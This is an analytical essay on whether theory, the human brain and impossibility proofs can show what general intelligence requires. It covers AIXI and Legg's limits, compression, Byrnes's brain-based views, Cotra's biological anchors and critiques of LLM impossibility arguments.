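A learner that has seen the bits 101 and must guess the next three faces eight possible continuations. Each bit is 1 in four of them and 0 in the other four, so any guess gets an average of 1.5 bits right across the eight. A brilliant learner therefore does no better than a coin flip or a learner that always bets against the pattern. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes from such results that "general learning" means nothing until somebody specifies which tasks are likely.

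The usual reply is that the real world is structured, so its problems are not a fair sample of all possible problems. Fewer than one in 500 strings of bits can be shortened by even ten bits, because there are too few short programs to produce more of them. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a small LLM from Meta, to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.9% of their original size, not counting the size of the model. Wikipedia is therefore very different from a typical string in the theorem's average, and the same is presumably true of most of what an AGI would have to learn.

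The theorems establish that every learner needs a bias, an assumption about which patterns are more likely. They apply to brains as much as to machines, and people still learn. An architectural argument based on them would have to show that an LLM's bias suits the world worse than a person's does, and by how much. That requires evidence about LLMs and the world, which the theorems don't contain.

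Solomonoff's bias is towards simplicity, a form of Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter defend it with a typical intelligence test question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, then 58 for k = 5. People prefer 10 because its rule is simpler, and test designers mark it as correct. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their focus on decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because the example shows what people call intelligent but does not show that the world is simple. Solomonoff's error bound is a better defence. It holds whether or not simple processes are common, although it guarantees little if the shortest description of the true process is very long.

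What counts as "simple" also depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes every program's length by at most a fixed amount, but Legg and Hutter admit that it can change which of two agents scores higher. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI stick to almost any fixed way of behaving, because it expects zero reward forever if it tries anything else. So even the ideal agent needs a sensible starting bias, which the theory doesn't supply.

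### Legg's limit on simple predictors

Solomonoff's method can be explained on a page, but in 2006 Legg showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no equally short universal method can run on a computer. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and only has to stop making mistakes eventually to count as having learned a sequence.

For any computable predictor p, there is a sequence that p gets wrong at every step. Its first bit is the opposite of p's first guess, its second bit is the opposite of p's next guess, and so on. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of p and a short instruction to flip each guess, so the sequence is barely more complex than p. A predictor that can learn *all* sequences of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Legg also shows that some predictors of roughly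 that complexity can learn them all.

Legg then proves that nobody can identify the powerful predictors by mathematical proof. Suppose somebody could prove, for a large n, that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could then search through all possible proofs, stop at the first such proof and print its predictor. The program needs to contain only the rules of proof and the number n, so it is much shorter than n bits. But the shortest program that prints such a predictor is about n bits long, which is a contradiction. For reasonable choices of proof system and reference machine, Legg puts the limit of proof at an n of around 1,000. He concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

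This result leaves room for a simple algorithm to produce AGI, because the sequences that short programs cannot learn to predict are extraordinarily slow to generate. Legg proves that one short program can learn every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2^n steps to produce, for all large n. If an AGI never has to predict a slower sequence, a short program is enough in principle. Legg's program is useless in practice, however, because it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. By the hundredth bit, a single prediction takes on the order of 10^60 steps.

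A second way around the theorem is to make a complex predictor with a simple procedure. Legg's measure covers everything in the predictor when it starts on a new sequence, including what it has already learned elsewhere. The code that trains an LLM can be fairly short, but the trained model is far more complex, mostly because of the training data. Someone who believes in a simple *learning* algorithm can therefore accept the theorem, because pretraining adds the required complexity.

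The missing proofs would guarantee that a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000, which an AGI doesn't need to do. People presumably can't do it either, because some of those sequences would take longer to generate than the universe has existed. Legg's result mostly counts against the hope of deriving a general design from first principles and certifying it before building it. It gives some support to the view that developers will find out what works by trying things. A theorem that assumed realistic limits on both the predictor and the world would be more relevant, but Legg expects that analysis to be much harder. Complexity theorists' attempts at it are the subject of a separate dispute.

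### Prediction as compression

The same mathematics also supports an argument in favour of LLMs. Pretraining lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the next token. This average is also the length per token of the text when the model is used to compress it.

The link is arithmetic coding, which starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next symbol a slice as wide as its probability. Delétang and colleagues illustrate it with the word "AIXI". Their example model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, so A gets the slice from 0 to 0.45. Within that slice, the letter I gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After four letters, the coder writes down a seven-bit binary fraction that lies inside the remaining slice. A decoder with the same model retraces the steps and recovers the word. Probable text takes fewer bits because it leaves a wider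 slice, and a point in a wider slice can be specified with fewer digits. A symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a symbol with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten.

A better predictor is therefore a better compressor, and Solomonoff's is the perfect version of both. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), the idea that prediction, compression and intelligence are connected long predates modern language models. One of its results was the Hutter Prize, which Hutter set up in 2006 to reward better compression of Wikipedia.

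Delétang and colleagues tested how well Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, could compress a gigabyte of image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech. It shrank the images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Much smaller transformers trained only on Wikipedia expanded the images to almost twice their original size or more. So a large model with varied training data had learned regularities that were not specific to language, or ways of finding such regularities in the data it was given.

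These figures leave out the size of the model, though a recipient would need the model to unpack the file. Llama 2 takes up 14 gigabytes, and including them raises its result for Wikipedia from 8.9% of the original size to about 1,409%, or fourteen times the original. Chinchilla is ten times larger than Llama 2. The penalty shrinks if a model compresses far more than one gigabyte, but Solomonoff's method favours short programs, and these models are very long ones.

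Proponents of text prediction as a path to AGI argue that good prediction is one half of AIXI and that pretraining improves it directly. They also argue that text contains the results of so much human reasoning that predicting it well eventually requires reasoning, just as predicting the last line of a bank statement requires addition. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) notes that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used compression in 2023 to explain why models learn so much from unlabelled data. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) provides empirical evidence for the link, reporting that models that compress text better also score better on tests of ability.

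The mathematics guarantees only that this path ends at the perfect predictor. It doesn't establish how far along the path AGI is, or whether anyone has the resources to reach it. Compression scores are poor milestones. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess English text one letter at a time, and estimated from their guesses that each letter carried between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information. Llama 2's result for Wikipedia is about 0.7 bits per character. The comparison is rough, because Wikipedia files are full of repetitive markup and the model had probably seen many of the articles. Still, this small 2023 model scored within the human range, and hardly anyone thinks it was generally intelligent.

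A language model's average prediction loss counts every token equally, although some tokens matter far more than others. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and that a new model raises its probability of getting that token right from 50% to 99%. The average loss falls by only about 0.001 bits per token, from a typical two or three bits. Guessing the author's favourite adjectives better could reduce the loss far more.

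AIXI also has to choose actions, which prediction alone does not do. A perfect predictor of chess commentary by weak players would reproduce their bad advice. Reinforcement learning is one way to add the ability to choose actions. Whether prediction and reinforcement learning together are enough for general AI with practical resources is an empirical question that the equivalence between prediction and compression doesn't answer.

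### Is generality a single thing?

Thane Ruthenis, who works on AI alignment, thinks we might learn more about mechanisms from mathematics than this. In his 2023 essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, he argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that any system that has it must have it in the sense that humans do. He cites two precedents. The first is that a set of rules for handling data either is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation, or isn't, and systems that fall just short are far less capable. The second is that a few reasonable demands on how beliefs should fit together lead only to the rules of probability. So the structure of reality may constrain some abilities such that "they can only be implemented one way".

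He then argues that general intelligence is such an ability. An agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it must rely on summaries. For example, it can think about a market without tracking every trader. Since it can't know what kind of object the next summary will involve, it must be able to model any kind. Ruthenis thinks LLMs lack this ability. If a user states that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, an LLM answers 2. He suggests it does this by putting the new name into an existing template for variables, and that it handles everything else with more abstract templates of the same kind. In his view, training creates the templates, and the finished model cannot make new ones.

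His precedents show less than he needs, because they establish what a system must achieve but leave the mechanism open. Turing-complete systems can all compute the same things, but they have almost nothing else in common. Some are electronic computers, and others are grids of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. If general intelligence is like Turing-completeness, many very different designs could have it. Probability theory determines the right answer to a problem of inference, but working it out exactly usually takes too much computation, and there are many ways to approximate it. Some theorems go further and show that a system that performs well must have an internal model of the world, but the conditions they assume are disputed.

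The essay's argument against LLMs is its claim about fixed templates, which is a hypothesis about what happens inside a trained network and doesn't follow from the mathematics. Ruthenis concedes that this hypothesis is very hard to test from outside, because the templates may cover nearly every idea people have had. He also admits that some LLM outputs make him nervously recheck his assumptions.

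Majumdar takes almost the opposite view of generality. In his framework, a system is an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a measure of performance and a budget. He proves that the same system can qualify under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. His short proof uses one task the system does well and another it does badly. The system qualifies if the first task is certain to come up, but fails if the second is.

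Another of Majumdar's theorems says that a system can stop qualifying when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a system must succeed on 95% of tasks, and there is at least one task it can't do. If that task becomes 6% of the total, the system no longer qualifies. Majumdar describes this as sensitivity to "arbitrarily small" changes, which overstates it, because his theorem requires the change to be larger than the permitted rate of failure unless the system was already close to the limit.

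These proofs assume so little that they apply equally to people, and Majumdar accepts that humans satisfy no formal notion of generality either. His results are therefore no evidence that AGI is impossible or far away. They give the earlier point about definitions an exact form, and that point also applies to the Legg-Hutter measure. Its weights of 2^−K(μ) are one choice of distribution, which favours environments with short descriptions over the ones where people work. A forecaster who cares about office jobs should use a distribution of office jobs, and there is no theorem about what those jobs require.

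### A theorist's bet

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, who researches AIXI and helped organize a reading group on it, made a bet that tested the theory's value for forecasting. He believed that intelligence has several parts and that LLMs had only some of them. In particular, he doubted that the methods that had worked for predicting text would also work for long series of decisions, the half of AIXI that pretraining leaves out.

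The bet concerned time horizons, which are measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR had found that time horizons on software tasks were doubling about every seven months. In *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, Wyeth criticized people who used this trend to predict AGI before 2030. He wrote that the trend was based on few data points. METR's extrapolation reached month-long tasks only between late 2028 and early 2031, and he thought important new ideas take at least a month. He also suspected that the trend had switched from one kind of progress to another, because models without reasoning training had levelled off at time horizons of a few minutes. These objections rested on his belief that "intelligence is pretty sophisticated" and not mostly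 brute force.

Wyeth bet Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, that no model would reach a time horizon of eight hours by 2027. In January 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, at about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Its successor, Opus 4.6, then reached about 14 hours (*METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI*, LessWrong). Wyeth conceded with most of a year still to run, and Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly. Wyeth now thinks very short timelines are more likely than not, and has added a note to his essay admitting that he seems to have been wrong.

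Late in 2025, before he lost, he wrote that expertise in areas such as AIXI might help less with these predictions than direct experience of the models. He also said he had underestimated how far models could get with chains of thought, and had been too sceptical that reinforcement learning would work with the same techniques as text prediction.

The theory separates prediction from action, but it doesn't imply that a good predictor will be slow to learn to act. That was Wyeth's own judgement, so its failure doesn't refute any theorem. He also had no quantity like the physicists' k to measure in current models. Extending a line through METR's past results worked better, although forecasting was still hard. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, someone who works at METR reports making predictions on 14 January for the whole of 2026 and finding the ones about software much too conservative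 by February.

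## Does the human brain show what is required?

Unlike AIXI, the human brain exists, and people can measure it. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts and has had a few decades of experience. Since people are generally intelligent, those amounts must be enough for at least one design. This is an existence proof, and it sets an upper bound. If m is the smallest power supply on which any possible general intelligence could run, then

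m ≤ 20 watts.

The bound applies to the best possible design. A 20-watt machine need not be intelligent, and the first AGI that engineers build might need megawatts.

### Byrnes's simple core

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, draws a much stronger conclusion. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that the brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack.

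Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The same kind of tissue learns to see, to speak and to plan. Experiments on ferrets give this view some support. Neuroscientists rerouted nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and that part developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does. The cortex is only approximately uniform, since its regions differ in their cells and in the thickness of their layers.

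Byrnes also offers an argument from the genome for anyone who doubts the cortex argument. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The brain has at least 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to specify the strength of each. The inherited part of human intelligence must therefore be fairly compact, and the rest must come from learning.

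Byrnes adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to the human brain. Any of the eight billion people who now have that brain can work out how to learn industrial design if they want to. Someone who takes the controls of an unfamiliar remote-operated robot gets much better within hours. Byrnes expects AGI to be a single design that likewise picks up each trade through continual learning.

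Byrnes also expects the new design to need little computation. He guesses that one gaming graphics chip could both train and run a human-level system. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, so this would be under 2 × 10^22. Once such a system did anything impressive, he thinks it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in essentially every domain. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes accepts the first two premises of an architectural argument, but he isn't confident of a long wait, since he says the new design will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

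He gives little support for the second premise. He believes that LLMs will never found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year without human help, but he describes his belief about their limits as one "which I won't argue for here". He does hint at an argument when he says that LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language created a new one with its own grammar, whereas an LLM trained without any grammatical text would not start producing it. But the children had each other to communicate with, and small neural networks that had to cooperate in a simulated world have also invented simple codes, with separate symbols for places and actions. Those codes were far short of a language, but they suggest that some of the difference comes from the training conditions rather than the kind of network.

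### Other explanations of the same facts

Evolution spent more than 500 million years selecting genomes that build good learners, so a newborn's brain does not start from nothing, and a fair comparison with an LLM might count this history as earlier training. The genome's small size limits how much knowledge evolution could pass on, but not how long it took to find a good learning algorithm, just as a twelve-digit combination is short but could take up to a trillion guesses to find.

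Byrnes accepts that a simple idea can be hard to find. In 2025 he gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize but which he thought might have an elegant proof. He also expected LLMs to remain research aids of the same general kind as search engines. That is harder to believe now that models complete some software tasks that take people more than a working day.

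Simplicity doesn't separate brains from LLMs either. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern LLM, but LLMs still took many years of research to reach their present abilities. The same could happen with a brain-like design. Its early versions would presumably be inefficient, so a laboratory might get useful work out of them on a huge cluster, perhaps combined with an LLM, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. This seems a better guess than Byrnes's 0 to 30 person-years, because new technologies rarely arrive in their most efficient form.

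The comparison with chimpanzees can also support the case for scaling. A human brain has roughly three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. If a few genetic changes and a much larger network account for the difference in intelligence, size may have mattered more than any new principle.

Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, which replace attention with other mechanisms. So far these roughly match transformers but do not clearly surpass them, which is consistent with two possible explanations. One is that a network's details matter less than its scale, in which case the cortex may be one of many adequate designs. The other is that all these networks share a limit because they all learn by gradient descent on the next token. Byrnes expects a very different algorithm to get much more out of the same computation, and notes that transformers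 and an older design, the LSTM, already improve at different rates as computation grows.

LLMs might also reach the brain's abilities in a different way. A company could prepare data and practice tasks for one trade after another, increasingly using AI to do so. Byrnes finds the amounts of computation and research this would take "ludicrously unnecessary and implausible". If the brain's method needs as little of both as he thinks, those amounts are unnecessary. But the first AGI can be inefficient, so the argument works only if those amounts are infeasible, and the brain provides no evidence about that.

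### Counting the brain's operations

Others have tried to put numbers on the comparison. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough. The one he trusted most starts from the brain's signals:

- The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons.
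- On average, each carries a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second.
- Reproducing the effect of one signal takes perhaps 1 to 100 operations.

The low figures multiply to 10^13 operations per second and the high ones to 10^17.

Physics provides a rough check on estimates of the brain's computing power. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. He was estimating how much would suffice, which may be more than the minimum, and he assumed the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

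In 2020 a $10,000 chip could perform about 10^14 operations per second, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10^17. If Carlsmith is roughly right, machines as fast as the brain have existed for years, but they lacked the software, including the trained weights.

### Biological anchors

Training takes far more computation than running the finished system. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, therefore used his work in a 2020 draft report to forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative AI". The term means AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She looked for biological quantities that might indicate how much computation training would take with 2020 methods, and called them biological anchors. The medians and weights below come from a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

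| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many weights as the genome has bytes, and very slow feedback | 10^33 | 10% |
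| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has helped. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor was too low. The highest median is ten trillion times the lowest.

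The lifetime anchor is the easiest to work through. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds. At Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second, a brain performs

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24

operations by that age. GPT-4's training took about twenty times as many, and GPT-4 was not an AGI by most definitions. So a transformer trained on text gets less general ability out of each operation than a child does, if the estimate for the brain is right. Cotra's median for this anchor is ten thousand times the raw product. Epoch AI gives two reasons for going higher: engineers' first designs are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and a low figure would have implied that some systems already trained by 2020 had a good chance of being transformative.

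The evolution anchor depends on much bolder assumptions. Cotra supposed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm. If a nematode performs about 10^4 operations per second, then animals performed roughly 2 × 10^41 operations over 600 million years of evolution.

Cotra then projected spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms. Her model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030 and a median date of 2052.

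### Does a different design use the same resources?

Yudkowsky thought this whole method was a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), written mostly as an imaginary conversation with earlier forecasters, he starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, bringing human-level AI with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but there was still no human-level AI.

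Yudkowsky objects that a different design consumes resources differently. The brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks the argument from computation is no better, and seems better only because people know less about how brains and future AIs use computation than about how they use energy. The amount of computation an AGI needs depends on how much its builders know, and nobody has a graph of that knowledge.

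He accepts the brain as an upper bound on what an ideal design would need, and is confident that people could eventually build something that needs less. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a fast chip could do more efficiently one after another. He also argues that the evolution figure was bound to be too high, because it is the amount needed to build a mind with no idea how minds work, and knowledge tends to grow. He concludes that it was wrong to treat the figure as equally likely to be too high or too low.

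In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the biological anchors method but still finds it useful for setting limits on the date. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he objects that Yudkowsky gives the impression that the method assumes modern machine learning will produce transformative AI.

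This answers part of the objection, since a ceiling can be useful even if the first AGI works quite differently. But the evolution anchor isn't a secure ceiling, because it counts only what nervous systems computed, and a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate the world they lived in. Intelligence may also have evolved here by luck. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved here is weak evidence of how often evolution would produce it.

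### How the forecast turned out

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He credits Cotra with seeing that added computation would drive progress, and with coming close on spending and chip prices. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. Later figures from Epoch AI put the improvement at about 200% a year. Cotra had relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, and had said she spent the least time on this part of the model. Alexander reports that effective computation, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently it is used, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

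In a simple projection, the difference in growth rates moves the date by about ten years. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34, about 11.5 orders of magnitude more. Training compute would reach the anchor in about 2041 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, or about 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than 2041 partly because she expected growth to slow. Alexander cites a recalculation that uses the newer figures in a later version of the model and gives 2030.

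He concludes that the model was impressively good apart from one number. That is fair for the trends, but the successes he can check don't involve the brain. There has been almost no test of whether any anchor is the right target, though the lifetime anchor has been partly tested. At growth of 10.7-fold a year, the largest training runs passed the equivalent of 10^28 operations in about 2025, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution followed that year. This is mild evidence that the anchor was too low, as Cotra suspected when she gave it a weight of only 5%.

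Alexander also finds that the new kind of AI Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by early 2026, although Yudkowsky's view that 2050 was too late has held up well. Alexander considers reasoning models too small a change to count. But these models use computation differently, with much of it going into chains of thought after training, so Yudkowsky's supporters can reasonably claim them as a partial success.

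### What the brain can bound and what it cannot identify

The best possible design for general intelligence needs no more than the brain uses, which is about 20 watts, probably no more than 10^21 operations per second, at most 775 megabytes of inherited instructions, and a few decades of experience. Medical cases can lower some of these limits. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and some of these children grow up with ordinary language and intelligence, so half a brain can be enough.

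LLMs already exceed several of these amounts. Training one uses far more power and text than any person uses, though a child also has years of sight and touch. If LLMs lack something that people have, it is probably something other than a larger amount of these, perhaps a better learning algorithm, as Byrnes thinks, or different experience, or suitable drives.

Studying the human brain can't establish which of its properties general intelligence requires, because nobody has a general intelligence without them to compare it with. Bakshi's necessity test is hard to apply for the same reason. Other animals provide a little evidence. Crows make tools and solve unfamiliar puzzles without a six-layered cortex, so those layers are probably not essential to flexible problem-solving, although crows fall well short of human generality.

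Studying the brain more closely may not settle the question soon. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied their field's standard methods to a simulated 1970s microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, the methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

Engineers could in principle avoid the question by copying a whole brain into software, since a complete copy would include whatever matters. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. But in 2020 Carlsmith reported that nobody had yet built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

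## Do proofs of limits rule out general intelligence in machines or transformers?

Copying a brain into software would work only if a computer can do what a brain does. Some researchers say they have proved that no computer can, or that no machine could learn to do it. A sound proof would be the strongest kind of architectural argument, because it would apply to future systems without anyone having to build and test them.

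### Landgrebe and Smith on machines of every kind

The broadest claim is that no machine of any design will ever be generally intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend it against objections to a book they first published in 2022. Their argument has four steps:

1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
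2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, either by writing equations or by training a network.
4. Therefore no computer will ever have human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term for systems that evolve, depend on context, stay out of equilibrium and have no stable set of possible states. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex, which is surprising, since astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. But they accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and say that LLMs have a good partial model of syntax. Their argument therefore depends heavily on how good a partial model has to be.

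Their formal argument for the third step concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so the typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 have about $13,150 on average, but the typical player has about 52 cents.

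A network's average error on its training data reliably predicts its future error only if future examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations from new distributions, so no training set can adequately sample it.

But Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, and anyone can model it exactly with a coin and two numbers. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple case doesn't carry over to real complex systems. That may be so, but then non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to model, and the third step needs other support. Their point about learning is also weaker than their conclusion. It shows only that a system has no guarantee of doing well when circumstances change. The system may still do well, as people usually do when they move to a foreign country without any such guarantee.

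Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation. They agree that people have this ability, and as materialists they hold that it comes from physical processes in the brain. So on their own view, a physical system can deal with an unpredictable world even though nobody has an adequate model of that system.

William Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) makes a related objection to Landgrebe and Smith's book. He distinguishes reproducing a brain's inner workings in detail from getting similar results by some other method. He thinks AGI needs only the similar results, and only to within the range of human ability. A self-driving car, for example, should have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it doesn't need a mathematical proof that it will have none. Engineers also built steam engines,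 though Landgrebe and Smith list them among the systems nobody can fully analyse.

Rapaport also finds that "cannot" in the book could mean either that no known mathematics can model complex systems or that no possible mathematics could. The book's evidence supports the weaker claim, but its conclusion depends on the stronger one. Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts, by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that such a procedure exists. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable derivation. They rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support their claim that the necessary mathematics will never arrive.

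Their new essay answers the objection that brains are physical and that, as Deutsch argues, a computer can simulate any physical object. They reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics. This is fair, because his proof assumes quantum theory, and whether quantum theory covers everything in a brain is an empirical question. They add that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure. This is true, but it is an obstacle to copying a particular brain particle by particle, which AI companies aren't trying to do. They also say that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path through an unpredictable world and would not predict it. This reply fails because an exact simulation of a competent adult would react to events as the adult does, and adults can't predict the world either.

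### Their case against the benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith also reject the argument that rising test scores show machines becoming generally capable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems on which the best models scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected programs that worked. Leading models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that they had seen them in training. SWE-bench Pro was designed to make such prior exposure less likely. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, although its tasks are also longer and more difficult.

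Remembered solutions make benchmark scores too high, while tests that reject correct programs make them too low. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad benchmarks are no evidence for their thesis, which is about every possible machine. They also say in a footnote that LLMs are very effective in software engineering when people carefully review their output.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that continually renewed tests will show that machines cannot cope with token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any fifty-word question is a new sequence, and AI systems have proved conjectures that nobody had proved before. Landgrebe and Smith think the weakness is already obvious from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by Apple researchers, but its puzzle results have other explanations.

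### A theorem about learning from people

A narrower claim is that machines cannot become human-like by learning from examples of human behaviour. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present a theorem to this effect. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations and of what people might do in them. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, such that

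Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

- s is a situation, described in n bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those a person might show in situation s.
- ε(n) is the margin over chance. It may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

If ten of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 10% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. Ingenia also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

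Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Assuming a widely held conjecture about hard problems, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling which is true is intractable, meaning that the work becomes infeasible as the strings get longer. Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first possibility would be true, and if repeated attempts failed, the second almost certainly would be. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

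Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they call existing systems decoys. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest go further and write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found the gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They describe the problem as learning from examples of human behaviour, but their proof lets the examples come from any source that a fast program could imitate. No fast method can learn from some of these sources, such as one that labels each string with a bit from a good secret code. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every source. Computer scientists have known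 since the 1980s that some simple functions are unlearnable, and the proof doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the unlearnable cases.

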